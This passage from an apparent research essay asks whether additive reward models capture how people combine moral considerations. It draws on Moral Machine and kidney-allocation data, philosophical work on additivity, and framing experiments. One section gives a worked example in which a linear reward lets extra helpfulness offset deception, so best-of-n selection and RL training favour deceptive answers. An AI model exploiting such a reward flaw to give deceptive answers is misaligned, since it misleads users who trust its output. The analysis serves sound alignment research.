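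Even the plain sum overfitted there. Its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice, was 1.005. Giving each option in every dilemma a probability of one half would have produced a loss of 0.693. Agrawal and colleagues fitted a single set of character values to everybody, and it predicted over 70% of choices correctly, although they used a different selection of dilemmas. Millions of strangers' choices seem to be more useful for predicting what one visitor will do than 69 of the visitor's own.

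The products also could not have represented the patterns that Agrawal and colleagues found, because the features were only the 20 kinds of character and did not include the crossing signal or the direction of the car. A product of two such features can represent that a man and a dog are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, but not that people excuse a child for crossing on red.

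### What 69 choices can reveal

Suppose a woman made 69 choices on the website. Two dilemmas in every 13 set the young against the old, so she saw about 11 of those. If the young were crossing legally in half of them and illegally in the other half, she made five or six choices of each kind. For shares near one half, the standard error of the difference between two groups of $n$ choices is about

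$$\sqrt{0.5/n},$$

which here is 30 percentage points. Her preference for the young would have to change by about 60 points between the two situations before a researcher could distinguish it from chance.

The drop from 64% to 52% when an adult joined the boy is clear in the pooled data because it is based on 11,578 choices of one kind and 5,745 of the other, for a standard error of 0.8 points. A researcher would need about 140 choices in each version of the dilemma to detect a change of that size in one person. A person's 69 choices could reveal a rule as strict as "never save anyone who crosses illegally", but not the moderate interactions that most of the experiments have found. One compromise is to assume that people share the same interactions and differ only in their weights, which would require far fewer answers from each person.

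The kidney data could support a proper search for interactions between particular features. Five features make only ten pairs, so a model with each feature, its square and every pairwise product would have 20 weights, with 24 choices per weight. The products could capture rules such as counting a patient's children only if the patient is young, but Wojtowicz and colleagues did not fit them to these choices.

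About 23% of the kidney questions repeated an earlier one, and people answered 6.9% of these differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that no model could get more than 93.1% of the repeated questions right. The plain sum got 89.9% and the version with squared terms got 92.5%, which would leave almost nothing for interactions to explain. But if the 6.9% is the share of repeated pairs with two different answers, a model could still match one answer in each of those pairs. The ceiling would then be about 96.5%, 4 points above the version with squared terms.

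### What the lost accuracy costs

Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated how much people would lose if a system used an additive model of their preferences when a model with squared terms was true. They averaged everyone's preferences, used the additive model to pick the better option in each comparison, and measured the benefit with the squared model. The loss was 0.9% for food, 1.1% for kidneys, 1.7% for the Moral Machine and 4.0% for responses from language models. It is small because the two models usually lead to the same choice, and little is at stake in most of the comparisons where they differ.

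The squared model has no interactions, so these figures do not measure how much ignoring interactions worsens prediction. For three of the four datasets, the figures also depend on a "true" model that had a higher loss on new choices than the plain sum. The kidney figure is the most believable, but it covers only choices between patients like those in the study.

Leaving considerations out of a model can reduce its predictive accuracy more than combining them badly. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured the loss from leaving considerations out, using 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts. The judgments concern creative and professional work, not morals, and include which jokes readers vote for, which patents examiners grant, and which papers conferences accept. Spangher and colleagues used automated methods to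 find criteria that predict these outcomes, scored every text on the criteria, and trained a language model to predict the outcome from the scores. They then trained a second model to predict it from both the scores and the text.

The model given only scores could combine them in any way, for instance by counting originality only when a text was clearly written. So if the model given the text predicted better, the criteria must have missed something. Written criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the model given the text could predict in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humor, creative writing and peer review. Replacing a sum with a more complex formula would not recover the rest.

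However, the method may understate interactions. Spangher and colleagues chose which criteria to keep with a sparse regression, which discards inputs with little predictive value. If that regression was additive, as such regressions usually are, it would tend to discard a criterion that helps in some texts and hurts equally in others, and the flexible model would be fitted without it.

### Small gaps and rare cases

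In the 2020 study of the Moral Machine, the network beat the sum with two penalties by 1.2 points. The sum could have been slightly worse everywhere, or it could have matched the network in 98% of choices and favored the wrong side in the other 2%. The example of the pregnant woman and the cat suggests that at least some of the loss is concentrated in a small share of choices. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on any particular kind of case, although it is a good guide to how the model will do on the same mix of cases. A system trained to seek high scores from the model may change that mix by making a rare kind of case common.

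Accuracy also doesn't measure errors that leave the favored side unchanged. If 90% of people would save a group and a model predicts 55%, its accuracy is the same as if it had predicted 90%. When Agrawal and colleagues added combinations of two features to their model, accuracy stayed at 76.4%, although the predicted probabilities improved. Errors in those probabilities still matter when developers train a language model on a reward model's scores.

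Collecting more choices at random is a slow way to find rare failures. Suppose a developer suspects that adding an adult changes how people judge a child who crosses illegally, and each version of the dilemma, with and without the adult, comes up once in a thousand choices. A random sample would need about 140,000 choices to include 140 of each. If the developer writes the two versions and asks people about them directly, 280 answers are enough.

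## Are departures from adding errors, or part of what people value?

A developer who finds an interaction in people's judgments still has to decide whether the reward model should reproduce it. Suppose a woman blames a man for ruining a laptop with coffee only if he spilled it on purpose. She would probably defend that view, so a model that blamed him for an accident would misrepresent her. But if she recommends a harsher penalty for a small theft only because she has just read about a large one, she might well withdraw her answer when someone points this out. A model that reproduced that answer would be copying a mistake.

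Philosophers have asked whether it makes sense for moral factors to interact, and psychologists have presented the same cases in different ways to see which judgments change.

### Kagan's objection to contrast arguments

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects that contrast arguments, which compare two cases that differ in a single factor, assume that moral factors add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives a classic example from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. The argument goes:

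1. The two cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die.
2. Smith's behavior is no worse than Jones's.
3. If a factor matters morally, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor.
4. So killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

Kagan attacks premise 3. The premise would be true if an act's moral status were the sum of separate contributions. If killing always contributed −5, replacing a killing with a letting die would change every total by 5, so a single pair with no change would prove that killing contributes nothing. But if factors combine in some other way, one pair is little evidence about the next. Kagan asks why the rule should be addition rather than, for example, multiplication. In another pair that differs in the same way, the killing may seem far worse. By the same reasoning, that pair would prove that killing is worse in itself,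 so the method would prove two contradictory conclusions.

Scott Hill has proposed such a case, in which a man finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him instead of letting him die. Hill thinks this is worse than what Jones did. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill argues that at least one of the intuitions must be mistaken, because the two comparisons support opposite conclusions about killing. That follows if killing has the same weight in every case, but if its weight varies, both intuitions could be right.

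Other philosophers doubt premise 2. Frances Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the boy back to life. Warren Quinn separates how hard an act is to justify from how much blame it deserves when nothing justifies it. The police need less justification than a neighbor to enter a home, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a neighbor. In the same way, Smith and Jones could deserve equal blame even though killing is harder to justify than letting die.

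Self-defense is a good candidate for a factor that removes the weight of another. Suppose a man is chasing a woman to kill her, and there is a pit in his path. She can push him in, or keep quiet and let him fall. Both seem permissible. Now suppose the man by the pit is an innocent stranger. Pushing him in to clear her way seems much worse than running past without stopping to warn him. In invented scores for wrongness:

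| | She lets him fall | She pushes him in | Effect of killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent stranger | 2 | 10 | +8 |
| Attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A contrast argument based on the attacker would conclude that killing doesn't matter, and one based on the stranger would conclude that it does.

An additivist can reply that killing the attacker still counts 8 points against her, but stopping an attack counts 20 points in her favor. Both acts would then be permissible without any interaction. We can test this reply by asking which act she should choose if either would certainly stop him. On the additive view, she ought to keep quiet, because that avoids the 8 points. If her choice makes no moral difference, killing no longer counts against her.

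Kamm uses a similar test on the runaway trolley. With five people on each track, a bystander clearly ought to leave the trolley alone, so killing counts for more than letting die. This is consistent with the usual case, where most people think the bystander may divert the trolley from five people toward one, because the extra lives saved outweigh the difference between killing and letting die.

### Letting context set the weights

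Someone who accepts these interactions can still think of moral reasoning as weighing reasons on a balance scale. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, gives each reason a default weight, which it has apart from any situation, and an embedded weight, which it has in a particular situation. Context sets every embedded weight before the reasons are weighed against each other. Coercion can disable a promise, reducing its weight to zero, and other facts can make a reason lighter or heavier. For example, a man who saves his wife instead of two strangers may have the same kind of reason to save each of them, with the marriage amplifying his reason to save her.

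Tucker's example of Bert and Ernie shows how letting weights change with context can preserve addition. If an act would benefit only Bert, or only Ernie, the reason for it has a weight of 10. If it would benefit both, the reasons have a total weight of 18 rather than 20. Tucker treats this as a change in the weights. For example, each benefit might weigh 9 when the other is present, so the weights still add up to the total.

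Dalia Drai objects that nobody could assign default weights in a principled way. Tucker replies that we can start from acts we know to be permissible and work backward to the weights, much as scientists infer what they can't observe from what they can. But if context can change any weight by any amount, some set of weights will fit any set of verdicts. We learn something from this method only if the same few adjustments explain many cases.

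Tucker's reply is also inconsistent with the additive rule that psychologists test, because it makes a reason's contribution depend on what else is true. Killing would have a weight of 8 when the victim is an innocent stranger and 0 when the victim is an attacker, so contrast arguments would still fail. This resembles a standard reward model for language, in which a network computes features from the whole text before a linear head adds them.

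The opposite approach keeps every factor's weight fixed and changes the rule that combines them. Suppose killing always has a value of 8, an attacker 0 and a stranger 1, and the values multiply. Pushing the attacker then scores 0 and pushing the stranger scores 8, with the same value for killing in both cases. But it is hard to say what it means for killing to contribute 8 points against pushing the attacker when removing those points would change nothing. A psychologist can answer that 8 is a scale value, an input to the rule that researchers measure in cases where it has an effect. A philosopher who thinks that a contribution must actually count for or against the act needs another answer. Developers don't need to settle this dispute, because a fixed value multiplied by 0 and a weight that context reduces to 0 produce the same score.

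Context-dependent weights could also avoid Keeling's dilemma, which is that no single cut-off fits both cases where either of two reasons is enough and cases where both are needed. Keeling thinks the dilemma is more serious than counterexamples such as the heat and the rain, because an additivist can't answer it by redescribing the reasons.

Suppose a guest may leave a dinner early if he or his child is ill, while a surgeon may operate only if the patient consents and the operation would help. If each reason counts as 1 when present and −1 when absent, one reason alone gives a sum of 0 in both cases, yet the guest may leave and the surgeon may not operate. To let the guest leave, his child's good health would have to count less against leaving when he is ill, perhaps −0.5, so that the sum is 0.5. The weights then depend on which other reasons are present, which separability rules out.

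### Adding without a constant effect

Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, argues that contrast arguments rely on a naive version of additivity. The example is Kant's view that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. This is a crossover. Naive additivity states that the value of two facts together is the sum of their separate values:

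$$v(X \text{ and } Y) = v(X) + v(Y).$$

Happiness would then make the same difference to everyone, so Kant would be wrong. But the formula also implies, absurdly, that every fact has a value of zero, because if $Y$ is the same fact as $X$, it gives $v(X) = 2v(X)$. The formula counts the overlap between facts twice, like weighing a phone and then adding the weight of the processor inside it.

Brown's corrected formula adds only what $X$ has not already covered:

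$$v(X \text{ and } Y) = v(X) + v(\text{not } X \text{, or } Y).$$

This version is compatible with Kant's view. Take four statements that each rule out one kind of person. Let "not both virtuous and happy" have a value of −9, "not both virtuous and unhappy" −1, "not both vicious and unhappy" 4, and "not both vicious and happy" 7. Three of the four statements are true of each person:

| Person | Sum | Value |
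|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | −1 + 4 + 7 | 10 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | −9 + 4 + 7 | 2 |
| Vicious and unhappy | −9 − 1 + 7 | −3 |
| Vicious and happy | −9 − 1 + 4 | −6 |

The same method works for any four values. Brown concludes that additivity has important consequences only when the parts can exist on their own. Every happy person is either virtuous or not, so we never have to value happiness by itself. But a man can pocket a tip without poisoning a dog, so it is a substantial claim that the badness of doing both is the sum of the badness of each.

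But contrast arguments don't need the absurd formula. Someone could coherently apply addition only to separate features, such as virtue and happiness, and hold that happiness always adds 8 points. Kant denies that happiness always adds the same amount, so a contrast argument against him would assume what it is supposed to prove.

### Two trolleys at once

Even if an interaction makes moral sense, people whose judgments show it may not want to keep it. One way to find out is to have them consider the cases together, since people generally try to treat similar cases alike. Comparison is known to change other preferences. When people assess job offers one at a time, they tend to prefer a $75,000 salary when similar candidates are offered the same amount to an $85,000 salary when similar candidates are offered $95,000. When they see both offers together, they tend to prefer the higher salary.

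Barak-Corren and Bazerman (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, tried this with two trolley dilemmas. In one, a switch diverts a runaway boxcar from three workers onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, a switch opens a trapdoor and drops a large man in front of the boxcar, which kills him but saves five. Some participants saw only one dilemma. Others saw both happening at once, with time to use one switch or neither:

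| Question | Divert, seen alone | Drop, seen alone | Divert, seen together | Drop, seen together | Neither, seen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you do? (first experiment) | 75.5% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 45.0% | 37.2% |
| What would you do? (second experiment) | 87.5% | 41.4% | 23.0% | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| What should you do? (second experiment) | 73.0% | 38.4% | 18.8% | 45.6% | 35.6% |

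Much of the fall in diverting could occur without anybody changing their mind, because someone willing to use either switch has good reason to use the one that saves five. Suppose everyone who would drop the man would also divert the boxcar. In the first experiment, 41% would then do both, and another 34.5% would only divert. So 34.5% should have diverted when both switches were available, but only 18.1% did. The same calculation for the other two rows leaves gaps of 23 and 16 points. Perhaps a fifth of participants therefore changed their approach, and most of them seem to have moved to doing nothing.

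Barak-Corren and Bazerman suggest that people who compare the dilemmas look for a principle they can state. "Save the most lives" and "never cause harm" are easy to state, and someone following either one would treat both switches the same way. The principle that distinguishes the switches, that one may cause a death as a side effect but not as a means, is hard for most people to put into words. They also consider whether people do nothing to escape a difficult choice. When they asked the 62 people who had used neither switch for a second choice, 37 chose to drop the man and 20 chose to divert the boxcar. So most of these people did not prefer to cause harm as a side effect.

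A third experiment found that the ranking of the two acts reversed when people compared them. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 10 (very moral), people who saw only one dilemma rated diverting 6.04 and dropping 5.00. People who compared the two acts rated dropping as more moral, though only by 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5. The order could not reverse if each act had one fixed score that people used to answer both questions, whether they reached that score by adding or multiplying.

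The experiments do not establish which ranking is mistaken. Comparing the dilemmas makes the number of lives easier to notice, but it also favors principles that are easy to state, and a sound principle can be hard to state. This is a particular problem for interactions, because "harm counts only if he could have prevented it" is harder to state than "harm is bad". Also, the importance of killing someone as a means changed here, and an additive model would include that as an ordinary weight, so the weights in a sum can be as unstable as an interaction.

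The way developers collect judgments may matter for the same reason. Labelers judge two responses together when they choose between them, but separately when they score one at a time, and the two methods could rank the same pair in opposite orders.

### Scaling condemnation up and down

Even when people judge both cases, their answers depend on where they start. Geiser, Silver and Small (2022), in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, asked 1,168 people how severely they would punish sexual misconduct by the comedian Louis C.K. and by the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose conduct the researchers treated as worse. The answers ran from 0 to 10:

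| Judged first | Punishment for Louis C.K. | Punishment for Weinstein | Difference | Gave both the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis C.K. | 4.9 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 6% |
| Weinstein | 5.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 17% |

Three quarters of the change in the difference came from harsher treatment of the lesser wrong. In two further experiments with invented crimes, such as stabbing one elderly person or two, people also gave more similar prison sentences when they judged the worse crime first. In a fourth experiment, people who chose which of two offenders deserved less punishment were more likely to call for equal punishment than people who chose which deserved more.

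The same researchers report seven experiments with 6,075 American adults in *Reluctance to Downplay*. After judging one wrong, people readily condemned a worse one more strongly, but often condemned a lesser one just as strongly as the first. In USC Marshall's *New Study Explores People's Reluctance to Downplay Moral Transgressions*, Ike Silver explains that calling an offense less bad can look like minimizing it, which reflects poorly on the person judging. In support of this explanation, the asymmetry was larger for judgments that bear on moral character and for wrongs that seemed especially important to condemn.

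If that explanation is right, the ratings partly express how people want to appear, and few would defend punishing someone more harshly merely because his case came second. A reward model should not reproduce this effect. The effect appeared in experiment after experiment, so a pattern's reliability does not prove that people endorse it.

The same reluctance might help explain why the size of an act affected praise more than blame in the experiments by Tan and colleagues. Calling one thief less blameworthy than another may sound like excusing theft, a problem that doesn't arise when calling one donor less generous than another. Labelers might similarly hesitate to say which of two harmful responses is less harmful, but distinguish them more readily if the developer asks which is worse.

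### Changing one's answer to the same question

People also give different answers to the same moral question on different occasions, as they did for 6.9% of the repeated kidney choices. This can happen even when a person's values are stable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone for whom patient A leads by 1 point chooses A 73% of the time. If the person's answers are independent, two answers to the same question will differ about 39% of the time, compared with about 9% for a lead of 3 points. Changed answers may therefore reflect a close choice rather than an error.

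*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of noise from variation in the values themselves. It also describes three ways people's preferences might shift during a long series of questions. A person might simplify their decision rule to save effort, make it more complex to take in more information, or abandon it because their values have changed. Later answers would reflect the person's considered view less well if fatigue had simplified the rule, but better if the person had noticed something important.

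Keswani and colleagues tested how such shifts affect active learning, which uses a person's earlier answers to choose the most informative next question. They simulated people whose preferences changed partway through. With few features, one of their two active methods recovered well. After drastic changes with many features, neither did better than asking random questions, because both still relied on answers that no longer applied. The simulations do not show how often real people change this way.

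A researcher can also mistake an interaction for inconsistency. In other simulations, the simulated people followed a decision tree or let one feature change the effect of another, but the researchers' method assumed a weighted sum. At best, the method found the closest sum, which still made many wrong predictions. Suppose a woman counts a patient's children only if the patient is young. She reliably favors parents among 35-year-olds but ignores whether 65-year-olds have children. To someone fitting a sum, she seems to care about children on some questions and forget them on others, although she is following her rule. Asking her the same questions again would show that she is consistent, because she would repeat her answers.

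### Which interactions look considered

An interaction looks like a considered judgment if people keep it when they see both cases together and can give a reason for it. The effect of willingness in Guzmán and colleagues' war dilemmas nearly meets this standard. Most people changed their answers when they judged the same scenarios again with willing soldiers or civilians. They could see what had changed, and it is easy to explain why a volunteer's death might count differently from a conscript's. But some may have assumed that the researchers expected a change.

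The interaction between fault and harm is also easy to justify, at least when someone had no control over what happened, as with the man whose colleague fainted against him. Its place in criminal law is some evidence that people still accept it after debating it publicly.

In the kidney interviews, the participants who gave weight to a patient's children only when the patient was young were using the patient's age to guess the children's ages, which the descriptions left out. If the descriptions included the children's ages, these participants might no longer need an interaction between the patient's age and having children. A developer who built that interaction into a model would misrepresent their views whenever an older patient had a small child.

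It is less clear how much of the interaction between loyalty and honesty people would keep. In the story of the husband and the needle, the interaction was only about half as large among people who rated all eight versions. The other half may have come from judging a version in isolation or from ratings crowding at the bottom of the scale.

The interaction between personal force and intention looks more like a product of the task. In the experiment designed to isolate it, each person read only one dilemma. Several studies that Barak-Corren and Bazerman cite found that people judge diverting a trolley less acceptable after considering pushing a man in front of it, so considering both acts seems to make people treat them more alike. It is also hard to say why using one's own muscles should make an intended killing worse. A person who can push a man to his death by hand may be more dangerous,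 but that is a judgment of the person's character, not of the act.

The effect of the order of good and bad deeds on people's judgments could be an error or part of what they value. People would probably stand by their answer if they were responding to Riley's motive, but not if they blamed Riley more only because they heard about the harm last.

Researchers could test all of these by showing people their own answers to two related cases and asking whether they want to change either one. Someone who keeps both answers and can explain the difference has endorsed the interaction. Researchers should vary which answer appears first, since people who see the harsher one first may be reluctant to soften the other.

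## When a linear reward model fits people's evaluations and when it misrepresents them

A developer who knows which interactions people would stand by may still want to score outputs with a weighted sum. The sum is adequate if its features include the interactions that matter, for example if the developer adds the product of intention and harm as a separate feature. Without such features, the sum can still work as long as the outputs it scores resemble those in the training data and nothing pushes the score far above the range in that data.

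Agrawal and colleagues tested the additive models of Moral Machine judgments on further dilemmas from the same website, so the test cases resembled the ones the models were fitted to. A reward model loses this advantage when a language model is trained on it, because the training changes the responses that the reward model has to score.

### A price for deception

Suppose people value an honest answer at its helpfulness, which is 1, 3 or 5, and a deceptive answer at −2 however helpful it is. Deception therefore switches off the value of helpfulness. The additive model that comes closest to these six values is

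$$\text{score} = 1.5 + 0.5 \times \text{helpfulness} - 5 \times \text{deceptive},$$

where "deceptive" is 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one.

| Answer | Helpfulness | People's value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Honest | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Deceptive | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Deceptive | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Deceptive | 5 | −2 | −1 |

People value each point of helpfulness at 1 in an honest answer and 0 in a deceptive one. A linear model has only one weight for helpfulness, so the fitted weight is 0.5 for both. The model's scores still correlate .96 with people's evaluations, and every honest answer scores above every deceptive one. A developer who checked the model on more answers like these would have little reason to worry.

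But in the model, enough helpfulness can also offset deception. Deception lowers the score by 5 and each point of helpfulness raises it by 0.5, so 10 extra points of helpfulness cancel the penalty. Helpfulness varies by only 4 points in the training data, so no deceptive answer there scores as high as an honest one. A deceptive answer with helpfulness 17 would score 1.5 + 8.5 − 5 = 5, one point above the best honest answer in the data, but people would still value it at −2.

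An honest answer with a helpfulness of 17 would score 10, so the model goes wrong only when a dishonest answer is much more helpful, by the developer's measure, than any honest one could be. For example, a man who wants evidence that his failing business will recover may rate an invented market study as far more helpful than anything true.

### What optimization does with the error

Suppose one in every thousand answers the language model writes is deceptive in this way, and the rest resemble the training data. If users see the first answer it writes, the reward model's error hardly matters. If the developer instead has the language model write 16 answers and shows users the one with the highest score, they see a deceptive answer 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 answers to choose from, they see one 63% of the time.

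Training on the reward has a similar effect. In the common setup, developers penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point, and the ideal result multiplies the initial probability of each answer by a factor proportional to

$$e^{r/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a lead of 1 point multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by about 22,000. A deceptive answer that was 10,000 times less likely than the best honest one would end up about twice as likely. The pressure doesn't stop at a helpfulness of 17 either, because every further point earns another 0.5.

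Collecting more data helps less than one might expect. Suppose the developer adds one deceptive answer of helpfulness 17, which people value at −2, and fits the sum again. The weight on helpfulness falls from 0.5 to about 0.05, and it now takes about 105 points of helpfulness to offset a lie. The model stops rewarding deception because it almost stops rewarding helpfulness. Honest answers of helpfulness 1 and 5 now score 2.9 and 3.1, although people value them at 1 and 5.

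Capping helpfulness at 5 works better, because no deceptive answer can then score above −1. A rubric of yes-or-no criteria has such a cap built in, since a response can't do more than meet a criterion. But meeting some criteria can still offset failing others.

The developer can also replace plain helpfulness with a feature that equals helpfulness in honest answers and 0 in deceptive ones. With a weight of 1 on that feature and −2 on deception, the score matches people's values exactly, including at 17. If people's values follow the same rule outside the training data, developers can optimize for this score as strongly as they like.

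### Weights that depend on which cases turn up

A change in the mix of cases can mislead a developer even without optimization. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) study evaluators who score something on several criteria and then give it an overall score, as peer reviewers and hotel guests do. They assume only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall score. Under this assumption, one criterion can scale another's effect or switch it off but can't reverse it, so the failures they prove don't depend on reversals.

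One of their results concerns the weights in a sum of two yes-or-no criteria. Applied to the coffee case, their numbers would be as follows:

| | No damage | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Not deliberate | 0 | 0 |
| Deliberate | 0.25 | 1 |

Intent adds 0.25 to the blame when there is no damage and 1 when there is. Damage adds nothing without intent and 0.75 with it, so intent matters more whether or not the other factor is present. Suppose the data contain no accidents that caused damage. A linear model with weights of 0.25 on intent and 0.75 on damage fits the other three cases perfectly, so the developer concludes that damage matters three times as much as intent. The model would also assign 0.75 points of blame to a damaging accident that people excuse completely.

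A linear model can give different weights to two equally important criteria. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if it is both honest and warm, and 0 otherwise, and the data contain ten honest but brusque answers for every warm but dishonest one. A least-squares fit gives honesty a low weight, because a higher one would overrate the many brusque answers, and gives warmth a high weight to compensate. If the model has no constant term, warmth gets ten times the weight of honesty. This difference reflects how often each kind of answer occurs in the data, not how much people value honesty or warmth.

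### Scores that no additive model can rank

Kitch and Shah also prove that some sets of scores defeat a much more flexible additive model. In this version, the developer may rescale each criterion in any increasing way before adding, and then rescale the total. The table uses numbers from their proof, presented here as a reviewer's scores for nine papers:

| | Low novelty | Medium novelty | High novelty |
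|---|---|---|---|
| Low soundness | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Medium soundness | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| High soundness | 4 | 8 | 9 |

Raising soundness from low to medium takes a paper of medium novelty from 2 to 5. Raising it from medium to high takes a paper of low novelty from 3 to 4. The second step lies within the first, so if the reviewer adds soundness and novelty, going from low to medium soundness must be worth more than going from medium to high.

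The rest of the table implies the opposite. Going from medium to high soundness raises a medium-novelty paper's score from 5 to 8, while going from low to medium soundness raises a high-novelty paper's score from 6 to 7. Like double cancellation, the argument uses only the order of the scores, so any additive model has to misrank or tie at least one pair of papers.

One mistake among nine papers would not matter much, so Kitch and Shah build larger tables from many slightly shifted copies of this one. They show that every pair of copies adds at least one more mistake, so the share of misranked pairs of papers stays above a fixed level however large the table gets.

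Their result on prediction error also covers models that include products of the rescaled criteria. A product lets the value of soundness depend on novelty, but only by stretching or shrinking every step in soundness by the same factor. Kitch and Shah construct a table with four levels of each criterion whose order would require those factors to change in two incompatible ways. So a developer who adds product terms may still miss some interactions. A separate feature for each of the 16 combinations would fit the table, but would give no basis for scoring a combination missing from the data.

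### What a worst case says about ordinary cases

Kitch and Shah say these errors are as bad as random guessing "up to a constant factor", but the constants in their proofs are small. The ranking proof guarantees that about 1 pair in 81 is wrong, whereas random guessing would get half wrong. For the table with four levels, the proof guarantees a mean squared error of at least 1/4,608 on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the table's average every time would give an error about 470 times as large.

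These are lower limits, and real models can do worse. But even the tables that Kitch and Shah designed to defeat additive models are largely additive. The best sum of a row value and a column value correlates .97 with the nine scores above and ranks 34 of the 36 pairs correctly. For the table with four levels, the correlation is .94.

A worst-case theorem shows that there is at least one pattern of evaluations for which every model of a certain kind fails. It does not show whether any real person evaluates things that way, or how often. Kitch and Shah also treat every combination of criteria as equally common in their results on error and ranking, but real papers and answers cluster in a few combinations.

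Their simulations are closer to a pattern that people might follow. In one, the overall score depends on the weaker of two criteria, so a high rating on one can't make up for a low rating on the other. With equal weights and five levels, the best linear model correlates .86 with this rule, but it gives the same score to an output rated 5 and 1 as to one rated 3 and 3, while the rule scores the second higher. In the simulations, which used varying weights and noisy scores, linear regression stopped improving after about 400 examples. With 1,000 examples, its error was over 13 times that of a method that assumes only that a higher rating on a criterion never lowers the overall score.

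The difference was smaller with real ratings. Kitch and Shah analyzed hundreds of thousands of Tripadvisor reviews in which guests rated a hotel overall and on six criteria, such as cleanliness and location. The more flexible method removed up to 69% of the error that a better model could remove, but that error was small compared with the variation in overall ratings among guests who had rated all six criteria identically. The linear model was therefore nearly as good at predicting the next guest's overall rating, but considerably worse at describing how guests combine the criteria.

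### Rankings that no weights can produce

A linear reward with a given set of features can be unable to express some rankings, whatever weights it uses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with a single feature and three responses, which have feature values of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the feature is bluntness. A positive weight ranks the responses from bluntest to gentlest, and a negative weight reverses the order. These are the only two of the six strict rankings that the reward can produce, so no weight can express the preferences of someone who likes the moderately blunt response best. Adding a second feature, such as the distance from moderate bluntness, would solve the problem.

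With $d$ features, a linear reward can produce every ranking of up to $d+1$ responses, barring coincidences such as three responses' feature vectors lying on a line. With more responses, some rankings are impossible. A language model may supply thousands of features, but a reward model has to score far more responses than that, so a linear reward still can't produce every ranking of them.

Nasipuri and colleagues also give an exact test for whether any weights could fit every preference. For each preference, they subtract the features of the other response from those of the preferred one. Suitable weights would give each of these differences a positive score. If some of the differences, each multiplied by a positive number, can add up to zero, no such weights exist, because positive scores can't add up to zero. Otherwise, suitable weights exist.

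A crossover fails this test. Suppose people like warmth in an honest answer but think it makes a lie worse, and the model's only features are honesty and warmth. Preferring the warm honest answer to the brusque one gives a difference of +1 in warmth, and preferring the brusque lie to the warm one gives −1, so the differences add up to zero.

Sometimes suitable weights exist, but the usual fitting method doesn't find them. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Luise Ge and others that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula can score one response above another even though everybody prefers the other. Later work found that adding products and powers of the features, up to a fixed degree, doesn't remove the problem.

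Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear reward reverses people's preferences. They used data in which groups of five people ranked four statements on each of 500 political questions, and a language model turned each statement into 768 features. A linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula reversed 17.5% of the majority's preferences and 2.2% of the unanimous ones. A linear reward on the same features, fitted by a method that directly penalizes reversals, reversed 1.4% and 0.4%. The linear form therefore accounted for very few of the reversals. The Bradley–Terry fit may have reversed more because the formula treats a three-to-two majority as a weak preference, so reversing it adds little to the fitting loss.

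However, the experiment checked both methods on the same rankings used to fit them. With 768 weights and at most 3,000 pairs, a method designed to avoid reversals can avoid most of them without having learned much about what people value. The experiment shows that suitable weights existed for these statements, but a developer also needs weights that work for statements nobody has ranked.

### Priorities that concern more than one case

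Some values are hard for any reward model to learn because they depend on what happens in other cases. Suppose a woman wants a program to distribute two identical gifts between her cousin and a stranger. She cares overwhelmingly about equality and very slightly about family. A developer asks her who should get the first gift. An equal split means giving it to whoever won't get the second, but she doesn't know who that will be. Equality therefore gives her no reason to prefer either person, and she chooses her cousin because of her slight preference for family. When the developer asks about the second gift, she chooses her cousin again for the same reason.

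From these answers, a standard model infers that she cares only about family, and it gives her cousin both gifts. Flanigan and Si analyze this problem and prove that no number of such comparisons would reveal her concern for equality, because her answers are the same whatever weight she gives it. By their measure, the resulting program is close to the worst possible one for her.

A model can also misrepresent a concern for fair shares. If the woman wants her cousin to get slightly more than half of everything, she will tend to favor the cousin in each separate question. The model then infers that the cousin should always win.

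Flanigan and Si show that the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to a special case of their theory, in which a person can always decide and can apply each of their priorities to any decision without considering the other decisions. A more powerful network that scores one output at a time would not help with equality, because the comparisons lack the necessary information.

The assumption that people can always decide causes a separate problem. A reward model uses only the difference between two scores. That difference can be near zero because nothing important is at stake, as when a trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, or because there are strong reasons on both sides. The model can't distinguish the two cases. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or calling the choice difficult, in 18 of the 20 transcripts from Keswani and colleagues'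 kidney interviews. In simulations of a person who could report being torn or indifferent, their method needed considerably fewer questions to learn the person's weights.

### Do neural reward models learn people's interactions?

A neural reward model can represent interactions within a single output, but whether it learns the ones in people's evaluations depends on its training. In the honesty example, a network could reproduce all six values and still give any score to a deceptive answer with helpfulness 17.

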